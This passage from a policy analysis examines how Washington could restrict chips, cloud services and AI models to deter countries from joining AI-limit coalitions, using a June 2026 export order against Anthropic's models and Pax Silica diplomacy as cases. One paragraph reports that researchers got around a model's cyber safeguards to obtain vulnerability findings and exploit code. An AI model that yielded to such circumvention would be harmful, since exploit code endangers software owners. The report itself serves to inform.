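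The law would probably not have stopped the president. Britain, for example, was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule and still faces no general licence requirement for advanced chips. The administration would have had to create one, and could have cited foreign policy as the reason. The Treasury Department handles international tax negotiations and also helped write the November rule, which suggests that officials could coordinate the two issues if the president asked.

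A binding AI treaty might provoke a stronger reaction than a digital tax. Britain's tax takes 2% of certain revenues, while a cap on training or a ban on non-compliant models could keep an American developer out of a market altogether. The Paris Call is harder to portray as discrimination, because several American companies signed it. Washington would also have weaker grounds to complain about a treaty that applied the same limits to companies from every country, though those limits would restrict American companies most if they were furthest ahead.

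### How coalition membership could become a licensing criterion

The most open method would be a new regulation. The bureau could either require licences for all members of a named coalition or tell officials to count membership against an applicant, and could justify this on foreign policy grounds. The November rule took effect three days after the bureau filed it, so a coalition might get little warning. But many likely members, such as Canada and Germany, can now buy advanced chips without a destination licence, so Washington would have to publicly impose a new restriction on close allies and accept the cost to American companies.

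A less conspicuous method would be for the Commerce Secretary to add coalition members to the five countries in the November rule. He would not need Congress, but he would have to explain why a member presented an unusual risk of diversion. Signing the Paris Call has no obvious connection with smuggling, but a stricter treaty could give him a better argument. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, American officials might object that foreign inspectors could learn too much about the hardware. The coalition could weaken that objection by agreeing in advance on what inspectors may see.

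Washington could also put the condition in a bilateral agreement, as an extra term for a country that wants a large supply of chips. This would require no change to the general regulations, and the condition might remain secret. It would work best with governments that plan very large data centres, since they would have the most to lose.

The least visible way to put pressure on a coalition member is to delay or refuse its buyers' export licences, which is already possible for countries whose buyers need them. Officials who review applications case by case could do this without mentioning the coalition. They would need only an instruction from senior officials that membership harms American foreign policy. Trump's rejection of international control of AI in his UN speech is not such an instruction, but it might make one easier to issue.

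Researchers could look for this by comparing approval rates and waiting times before and after countries join, using non-members with similar smuggling risks as a control group. They would need licensing records that the American government normally keeps confidential. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would be good cases to watch, since both signed the September appeal and have buyers who need licences.

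## Cut-offs of cloud services and AI models

Cutting off a country's access to a cloud service or AI model takes effect much faster than cutting off its supply of chips. Suppose two banks in the same country use AI to check payments for fraud. The first runs an open-weight model on its own chips. The second sends each payment to an American developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. If the US government stopped chip sales to the country, it might be months before either bank noticed. If the government ordered the developer to stop serving the country, the second bank would lose its fraud checks the same day.

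### How a service cut-off works

Some users may not know they depend on a particular model. Companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, and some of these switch to the newest model automatically, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An order against one model can therefore interrupt services sold under other companies' names.

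A provider can also restore a service almost as quickly as it withdrew it. A manufacturer that cancels a chip order may sell the chips to someone else, and the original buyer then has to wait for new ones. A government can try a service cut-off for a week or two without losing much, and offer to end it as soon as the customer complies. The main risk is that the customer finds another supplier in the meantime and stays with it.

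In principle, a provider can cut off a single customer, such as a foreign ministry, by closing its account. Excluding everyone of a given nationality is much harder, because a Texan company may employ Canadian engineers, and a company in an excluded country may buy access through a subsidiary elsewhere. A provider can also offer some customers only an older or weaker model, which does less damage and attracts less attention than closing their accounts.

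American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Sanctions of this kind usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, as the law professor Théodore Christakis explains in *The Anthropic episode*. To use this law against a country that had joined an agreement to limit AI, the president would have to say publicly that the country, or something it had done, posed such a threat. Export control law requires no such declaration, and the Commerce Department used it in June 2026 to restrict two AI models.

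### The order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few approved organisations could use it, to defend their own and other people's software.

Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The American government learned of their report. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused a request from officials to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

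At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

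Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the approved partners as a set of American organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

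By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and supply computing power for government tests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Washington thus obtained concessions from Anthropic before or as it lifted the restrictions, but no public account suggests that it asked a foreign government for any.

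### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the use of such a letter ordinary, but its coverage of every foreign national in the world unprecedented.

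The letter cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covers civilians in countries such as Portugal. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against every country.

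Both grounds also depend on whether a person who uses a model from abroad has received an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The model's weights**, the numbers that make it work, are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But they stay on the provider's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them directly.
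- **The model's answers** might count as technology if they contained information needed to build or use controlled goods, such as tools for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the running model** is the broadest category and the hardest to fit into existing law.

The letter named the two models but, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, did not identify any controlled goods that their answers might help someone build. The government's case therefore relied mostly on treating access as an export, contrary to the Commerce Department's long-standing advice on remote access. The department also said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code.

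The department could reply that a model's answers can reveal a good deal about it. In distillation, a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument weak, based on a comparison with finished software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but export rules still do not count giving that program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

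Many in Congress had also thought that existing law fell short. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that current controls did not cover such access. The bill was still pending at the end of June, but by then the department had already acted as if it could control remote access.

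The bill's wording is broad enough to matter to American allies. Michael Baumgartner, one of its supporters, said in the House debate that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, applies to any "foreign person" if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use of an item could seriously threaten American national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The bill would be an awkward basis for punishing countries that join an AI treaty, because the threat has to come from how someone uses the item, and a hospital's use of an American model does not become more dangerous when its government signs a treaty. The bill would also leave open whether a model is a controlled item.

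The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies did not settle the matter either, because it controls the chips in those data centres, not the use of AI models.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It claimed, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

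These legal doubts would have given a foreign government little reassurance. Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, although it thought the order was wrong. A cut-off can do six months of damage before a court overturns it, and an American company that depends on the Commerce Department for other licences may prefer not to sue at all.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Foreign governments had already spent two months trying to get access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

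At first the programme included the American and British governments and about 50 companies and other organisations, most of them American, according to Information Age. In mid-April Anthropic said it would add British financial institutions within a week. At the start of June it extended the programme to organisations in 15 more countries, including Australia's government and some Australian companies. Anthropic did not name the other countries.

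The European Union waited longer for access. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without reaching an agreement, and in late May it sent officials to San Francisco to press its case, according to The Next Web. A few days later Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But ENISA was not testing the model until September, more than three months later. By then the model was Mythos 5, and ENISA did not get the latest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

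There is only poor evidence that the delay was a penalty for the EU's strict AI law, though a suspicious official in Brussels might have taken it as one. OpenAI is subject to the same European law and the same American government, and it gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies restricted their models differently, but it suggests that the obstacle lay in Anthropic's talks with the EU or in Washington's dealings with Anthropic. The June order, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access, could account for part of the wait.

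Anthropic seems to have chosen the programme's early partners itself. It looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, according to its post on the programme's expansion. That criterion favours countries with large software companies and banks. A small state whose hospitals use the same software would benefit from the repairs, but its security agency would have little claim to a place in the programme.

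After 12 June the American government had a direct say in who got access. On 26 June it allowed some American organisations to return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to expand access to its other partners at home and abroad. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. A foreign agency that wanted the strongest model had to persuade a company in April, and by late June it might also have needed the Commerce Department's agreement.

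A supplier could delay a coalition member's access to a new model, just as officials could delay its chip licences. Favouritism would be hard to prove while neither companies nor governments publish a full list of who has asked for access and how long each applicant has waited.

### The dispute over the kill switch

European politicians reacted to the June order within hours. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch", meaning a foreign government's power to turn off technology Europe depends on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, made much the same point, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

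The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) said that the kill switch was "no longer a hypothesis" and that the order was a step towards making it normal to cut off foreign users. It added that the risk had already materialised in quieter, more targeted cases. On this view, the precedent matters more than Washington's motive, because officials who have used a power once will find it easier to use again.

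Christakis replied that the order was not aimed at Europe or any other ally. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When the company refused, officials needed a legal tool that would work at once. American law has no recall power for AI software like the one that covers unsafe drugs. A law from the Korean War era lets the president direct industrial production, but it is better suited to making companies supply things than to making them stop. Export controls were available immediately, and they apply to foreigners. In his view, the order singled out foreigners because of the law officials used, so the nationality restriction is weak evidence of whom they were targeting.

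His account fits the facts of 12 June better than the idea that the shutdown was an attack on Europe. A government that wanted to hurt Europeans would have had little reason to accept a shutdown that also cut off American companies from the model. Sacks's public version also supports this explanation, although he was defending the administration. The exemption of 26 June fits less well, since some American organisations regained Mythos 5 while foreign partners waited. But other American partners also waited, and Fable 5 stayed off for everyone, so the exemption showed at most a mild preference for American organisations.

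Christakis criticised Washington for its secrecy, its failure to warn allies and a reported ninety-minute ultimatum. He also thought nationality was a poor test of danger, because the order barred a French engineer defending a power grid but did not address an American criminal. He accepted that Europe's dependence was real.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, because "kill switch" can mean two things. Rozenshtein uses it to mean the ability to turn off a model that foreigners use, which the United States showed in June that it has, and accuses nobody of targeting Europe. The phrase can also mean a weapon that Washington deliberately used against its allies, but the public evidence is against that claim.

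The June order may also have been aimed at Anthropic itself. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that officials were concerned only with Anthropic, but OpenAI kept selling its existing models and agreed to a slower launch.

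If the order was partly a punishment, it would be the closest thing so far to evidence that an American administration will restrict access to AI over a disagreement about how people may use it. But the target would have been an American company, and foreign users would have lost access because of a dispute they weren't part of. A state that relies on one developer would have to worry about that developer's relations with Washington as well as its own.

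### What a government considering a coalition could infer

The order was strong evidence that Washington can quickly cut foreigners off from a frontier model. It took only one letter to one company, with no new law and no cooperation from allies. The order was weaker evidence that Washington can do this selectively, because the ban covered all foreigners and Anthropic could not even separate them from Americans. Companies may now build better checks on who their users are, which would let them keep serving Americans during the next ban and make it easier to exclude the citizens of a single country.

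The episode is also weak evidence of how much a serious cut-off would hurt, because users had had Fable 5 for three days, hardly long enough to come to depend on it. Afek Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, wrote during the ban that Europe was not much worse off, since GPT-5.5 was comparable for most purposes and open models were only months behind. In the decision rule, the loss *L* was small and the replaceable share *a* was high. Losing cloud services would do more harm, and could stop a ministry from working whichever AI model it used. Shamir notes that European governments have built these services much more deeply into their administration than American AI models, and the EU relies on foreign companies for about 70% of its cloud computing, according to the official figures that Nolan cites.

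The order gives a government almost no evidence about intent. Because Washington made no demand of other states, a government had reason to raise its estimates of the chance of losing access inside a coalition (*p*) and outside one (*q*) by about the same amount, so the order gave it no new reason to stay out.

A ban on one country's citizens soon after it joined an agreement, or an offer to restore access if it left, would be much stronger evidence of leverage. The order in which customers regained access after a general ban would be a subtler sign. In June officials readmitted a group of trusted partners first, and they did not have to explain publicly why they had chosen that group. A later administration could impose a ban for a sound security reason, readmit most allies within a week and leave coalition members until last. For some time, those members would have trouble telling whether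 the delay was pressure or ordinary caution.

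## Conditions attached to technology and security partnerships

A supplier state can penalize countries for joining an agreement on AI limits even if it bans no exports. It can offer a group of partners extra benefits, such as investment, faster customs clearance or help with buying its technology, and exclude any partner that joins the agreement. The excluded country can still buy chips and models on ordinary terms, but it loses the extra benefits.

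### Why exclusion can deter

Excluding a partner takes less effort than cutting off its supply. Officials need no export rule or declared emergency, and the supplier's companies keep most of their customers. If the partnership is non-binding, the excluded government has no treaty to invoke. It may also struggle to show that anyone punished it, because a country that isn't invited to a working group might have been left out for having little to contribute.

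The penalty cannot be larger than the benefits of the partnership, so *L* in the decision rule covers only those benefits, which may be worth far less than the country's whole supply of chips and models.

A small loss can deter a government that thinks the loss is nearly certain. The country in the earlier example risked a loss of 10 from a cut-off, and the deterrent came to 2.1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same country would lose only 2 if a partnership ended, and that it could replace 20% of that. If it expects an 80% chance of exclusion after joining a coalition and a 5% chance otherwise, the deterrent is (0.8 − 0.05) × 2 × 0.8, or 1.2. The possible loss is a fifth as large as before, but the deterrent is more than half as large. A supplier might therefore prefer a mild penalty that everyone expects it to carry out.

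### What Pax Silica offers and asks

Pax Silica is a non-binding, US-led partnership on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the Observer Research Foundation's American branch describes a "hub-and-spoke" design in which the United States adds bilateral agreements to the shared declaration, so it can ask each partner for something different.

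The main benefit in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* is that signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which includes frontier models, computing power, chips, minerals and energy. In return, signatories support cooperation in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not mention AI regulation or forbid membership of another organisation.

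Most other benefits are still only planned. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system that would check shipments of AI equipment and speed up qualifying cargo, starting in Panama. Bean found few tangible results by August and warned that the partnership would suffer if members saw no clear benefits.

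Membership has not protected countries from American export controls either. Singapore, a founding member, signed a second Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. The next day the Commerce Department filed the rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore. The partnership's second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, took place while the United States was barring most foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister who attended, describing his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

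For now, a country expelled from Pax Silica would probably lose little. It would lose more if American officials began to consider membership when deciding on export licences. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian commentators already expected something similar and called the group a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

### The promise of pro-growth regulation

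At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement. Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, it directly concerns regulation, so it could conflict with limits on AI.

In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories say they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation". They want companies and citizens to be able to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". They also intend to "expand access to AI compute", help companies invest in new data centres and explore joint exports of AI technology.

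Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, explained the purpose more bluntly, telling the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) similarly describes the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The declaration itself is milder. It does not mention strict regulation, and its verbs, "aim", "support" and "endeavor", leave a government plenty of room to argue that its own rules comply.

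How much the statement conflicts with an AI agreement depends on the agreement. A signatory could join the Paris Call without difficulty, since shared testing helps make AI "secure and trusted". The September appeal's demand for mandatory testing before release would slow some companies, but a government could defend it on the same grounds. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is much harder to reconcile with the statement, because a country cannot easily expand access to computing power while it caps training runs and puts almost all of its best chips under monitoring.

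Even then, the conflict would be political, because a non-binding statement cannot make a treaty unlawful. But American diplomats could remind a government of what it had signed, and its own trade ministry might agree with them.

The statement reflects a broader American position. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, combined an offer of American AI with the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). However, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the administration sees some use in working with allies on particular harms. This suggests it would object less to a narrow agreement than to an international body with authority over AI.

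### Government backing for American packages

The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers a complete system. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries, and the Commerce Department chooses which ones the government will support. Companies had submitted 78 applications to the program by early July, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

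The South China Morning Post reported that no company in a group may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern", a category that appears to include China. This condition applies to the sellers and does not depend on which agreements the buyer's government has joined. The selected packages will receive "the full weight of US diplomatic and financial backing".

The program could still increase American leverage. A hospital system that buys its chips, models and security software together will find it harder to replace one of them later, which lowers *a* in the decision rule. Government financing also gives Washington something new to withhold. An official could delay a loan for reasons unrelated to export law, and the buyer probably wouldn't learn why.

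### Kazakhstan joins both groups

On 25 June 2026 Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. It also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). On 16 July it was among 29 governments that signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke at an AI conference in the city, where he sat beside Xi Jinping.

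Kazakhstan depends most on the United States for chips. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its two best-known Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published.

Kazakhstan's government now wants a much larger supply of chips. In June its AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia, for a site beside the coal-fired power stations at Ekibastuz. The minister says the site will have 100,000 graphics processors, including Nvidia's newest types, at a planned cost of $10 billion. The project would be more exposed to a change in US policy than any other in Kazakhstan.

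Kazakhstan also has things that the United States wants. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum, and a company there plans to produce gallium, a metal used in some chips. It also lies on the Middle Corridor, a trade route between Central Asia and Europe across the Caspian Sea.

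China is Kazakhstan's neighbour, one of its main trading partners and a supplier of AI. The Chinese company 01.AI helped to launch AlemLLM, Kazakhstan's national language model. Kazakhstan therefore had practical reasons to join both groups, and doing so fitted its long-standing policy of working with rival powers.

### The letter telling partners to choose

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement (Martina 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). The letter's central warning is that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official confirmed its purpose, telling Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". A country that joined China's framework would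 lose its membership in Pax Silica.

According to Reuters, the penalty in the draft was exclusion from the partnership. Its report does not mention export licences, the Ekibastuz site or existing contracts. Kazakhstan had waited for an American licence before, so it might reasonably have worried about all three, but the State Department had not threatened any of them.

The draft letter looks more like a penalty for joining WAICO than a description of an unavoidable conflict between two commitments. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no exclusivity clause. The best American argument is based on the promise to protect sensitive technology. Washington could legitimately complain if a WAICO project gave Chinese engineers access to a data centre full of restricted American chips, but it could address this by requiring Kazakhstan to keep the project and the data centre separate. The draft instead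 objected to membership itself.

For most recipients, the letter would have been an attempt to deter them from joining WAICO, since Kazakhstan was the only Pax Silica member known to have joined. Kazakhstan would have had to reverse a decision that its president had just celebrated in Shanghai, which is harder to enforce than a demand not to join.

The State Department does not seem to have sent the letter. In *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Astana Times, 9 November 2026), Allen Alekeyev wrote that it had not been sent and that the wording could still change. By early December there was no public sign that it had been sent. The leak may have had some of the same effect as sending it, since every intended recipient now knows what American officials were considering.

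### What Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan did next

Kazakhstan's government said nothing in public about the letter and continued to work with China. On 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). They are also working on specialised models for managing water.

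Uzbekistan had signed the WAICO agreement and wanted closer AI cooperation with the United States, but it did not belong to Pax Silica. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said at a technology forum on 24 August, "As a developing country, we want to have access to all available technologies." He praised American chips and models, and noted that Chinese open-source models were much cheaper.

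Work with American companies also continued. On 2 October, Kazakhtelecom, one of its affiliates and Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that construction was under way in Ekibastuz by the end of November, and that the first phase, three data centres with a combined 304 megawatts, was due in 2027. The plan is to reach one gigawatt eventually. The article treats electricity and water as the main obstacles, which suggests that officials did not expect Washington to block the chips.

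Alekeyev argues that Kazakhstan gives each power a different role. It offers to help Washington promote voluntary safety rules that American companies signed at the White House in September, and it offers Beijing its presence in a new institution. This may make it easier to postpone choosing between them, though he also thinks the draft letter shows how little room to maneuver the country has left.

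Kazakhstan was not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco declaration in November. This is weak evidence that it was being quietly punished, because most Pax Silica members did not sign either and the occasion was a retreat for founders. The five working groups that the declaration proposed will be a better test. If Kazakhstan asks to join the supply chain group, where its minerals matter most, and Washington refuses without giving a reason, the case for a penalty will be stronger.

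Kazakhstan has so far stayed in WAICO despite an unsent threat from Washington. This is weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat Washington had actually made, and weaker still if that threat included chips. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, expects his country to keep cooperating with China, but he told Aliya Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, that much depends on how far Washington goes.

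### How far the case applies to AI limits

WAICO is a rival organisation for cooperation on AI, not a coalition to limit it, and Washington's main objections to WAICO would not apply to most such coalitions. According to Reuters, American officials hoped that making countries choose would deprive China of resources in the AI race. A group led by France or Canada that shared safety tests would not send minerals or chip technology to China. Washington would therefore probably respond less strongly to an ordinary AI-limit coalition than the draft letter suggests, though a coalition in which China was a leading member might provoke both objections.

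Other evidence supports this. On 15 November, Washington welcomed ten governments to the San Francisco declaration. They included Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had signed the September appeal, and Britain and Japan, which had been added to the list of Paris Call signatories less than a week earlier. Kazakhstan also signed the September appeal and reached its agreement with Firebird eleven days later. The European Union joined Pax Silica in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), although it already had the strictest AI law of any large market. Canada signed both AI texts and is not in Pax Silica, but Bean listed its absence among the criticisms of the group in August, before either text existed.

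The United States has not excluded partners for supporting mild limits on AI, or even for having a binding domestic law, but none of these governments had accepted an international cap on training.

The State Department could easily reuse this method. It could replace "duplicative initiatives" with a phrase about agreements that restrict innovation, and cite the AI Opportunity Statement as the promise that a coalition member had broken. It already has a list of 35 governments to write to. American officials could also use the San Francisco declaration's working group on innovation policy to raise such objections in private, before a government has announced a position.

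Kazakhstan's bargaining power is harder for other states to match. It supplies more than a quarter of the uranium for American reactors, which makes it awkward to expel from a supply chain partnership. The United States would find it much easier to drop a small state that buys American AI and sells nothing scarce.

### China's own leverage

Xi Jinping presented WAICO as part of a Chinese alternative to the American approach to AI governance, and promoted China's open-weight models to countries that cannot afford or obtain the best closed ones. Aida Haidar reported in the Astana Times article *Experts: Kazakhstan's AI Balancing Could Challenge Old Logic of Geopolitical Rivalry* (2026) that China's foreign ministry promised closer coordination on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. WAICO members may hope for cheaper technology, training and a say in those standards.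 American partnerships aim more explicitly to keep sensitive technology away from outsiders.

Reuters reported that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading AI models. Beijing cannot recall open-weight models already released, but restrictions would let it decide which countries receive later models, and WAICO membership would be a convenient criterion. No public evidence suggests that it has decided to do this.

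Such restrictions would also make American threats more effective, because governments would have a weaker alternative to American models.

China has stronger leverage over materials. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them. Reuters describes China's near-monopolies over critical minerals as a "retaliatory weapon" in the tariff war with the United States. Unlike President Trump's threat over digital taxes, China's controls restricted supply. This shows that Beijing will restrict supply under pressure in a trade dispute, but not that it would do so over a treaty on AI.

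It is unclear whether China would want to keep states out of a coalition to limit AI. It had not signed the Paris Call as of 10 November, but the declared work of its own organisation, WAICO, includes governance rules, so Beijing may prefer to shape limits through WAICO than to prevent them. It might object most to a coalition dominated by Washington or its allies. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) dismissed the American-led group as an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. A Western coalition that shut non-compliant Chinese models out of its markets could expect similar criticism, and members that rely on Chinese minerals would have to consider whether China would also restrict supplies.

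Japan, for example, buys American chips and AI models, and its manufacturers need materials from China. A strict AI agreement could annoy both the American and Chinese governments, for different reasons.

### AI access in defence partnerships

A condition on AI access would be hardest to detect, and perhaps hardest to refuse, in military cooperation. An ally can replace an AI office assistant with a slightly weaker model, but it has fewer options if its air defences or intelligence analysts use an American system that must exchange data with American forces.

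Some partnerships already combine security and AI. In January 2026 the United States and Israel launched a partnership on AI and other critical technologies, which they called a cornerstone of Pax Silica, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026). Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement and an AI partnership with the United States during one visit to Washington in November 2025. Such Gulf deals appeal to both sides because the Gulf states bring money and ambition and the United States brings technology and expertise, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, also includes joint work on military AI.

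None of these arrangements is known to make AI access depend on a partner's position on AI rules. Neither Australia nor Britain has reported any consequence for AUKUS from signing an AI text. But governments keep many details of defence cooperation secret, so the absence of a public condition is weaker evidence that none exists in AUKUS than in Pax Silica, whose declaration is public.

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) argued in July that the White House had begun to judge partners by how much they could help the United States win the AI race, while denying some of them access to the most powerful models. If officials apply that standard to defence, they could see an ally that supports a cap on training as an obstacle to American strength, even if it buys American weapons and meets its NATO commitments.

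## Whether a threat to withhold access would be believed

A government warned that it could lose access to chips or models has to guess whether Washington would carry out the threat. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses money and goodwill, so it may be bluffing even if it has full legal power to act. The government also has to guess whether it would keep its access by staying out of the coalition. In the decision rule, these guesses are *p*, the chance of losing access after joining, and *q*, the chance of losing it without joining.

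### Lost sales and the influence of companies

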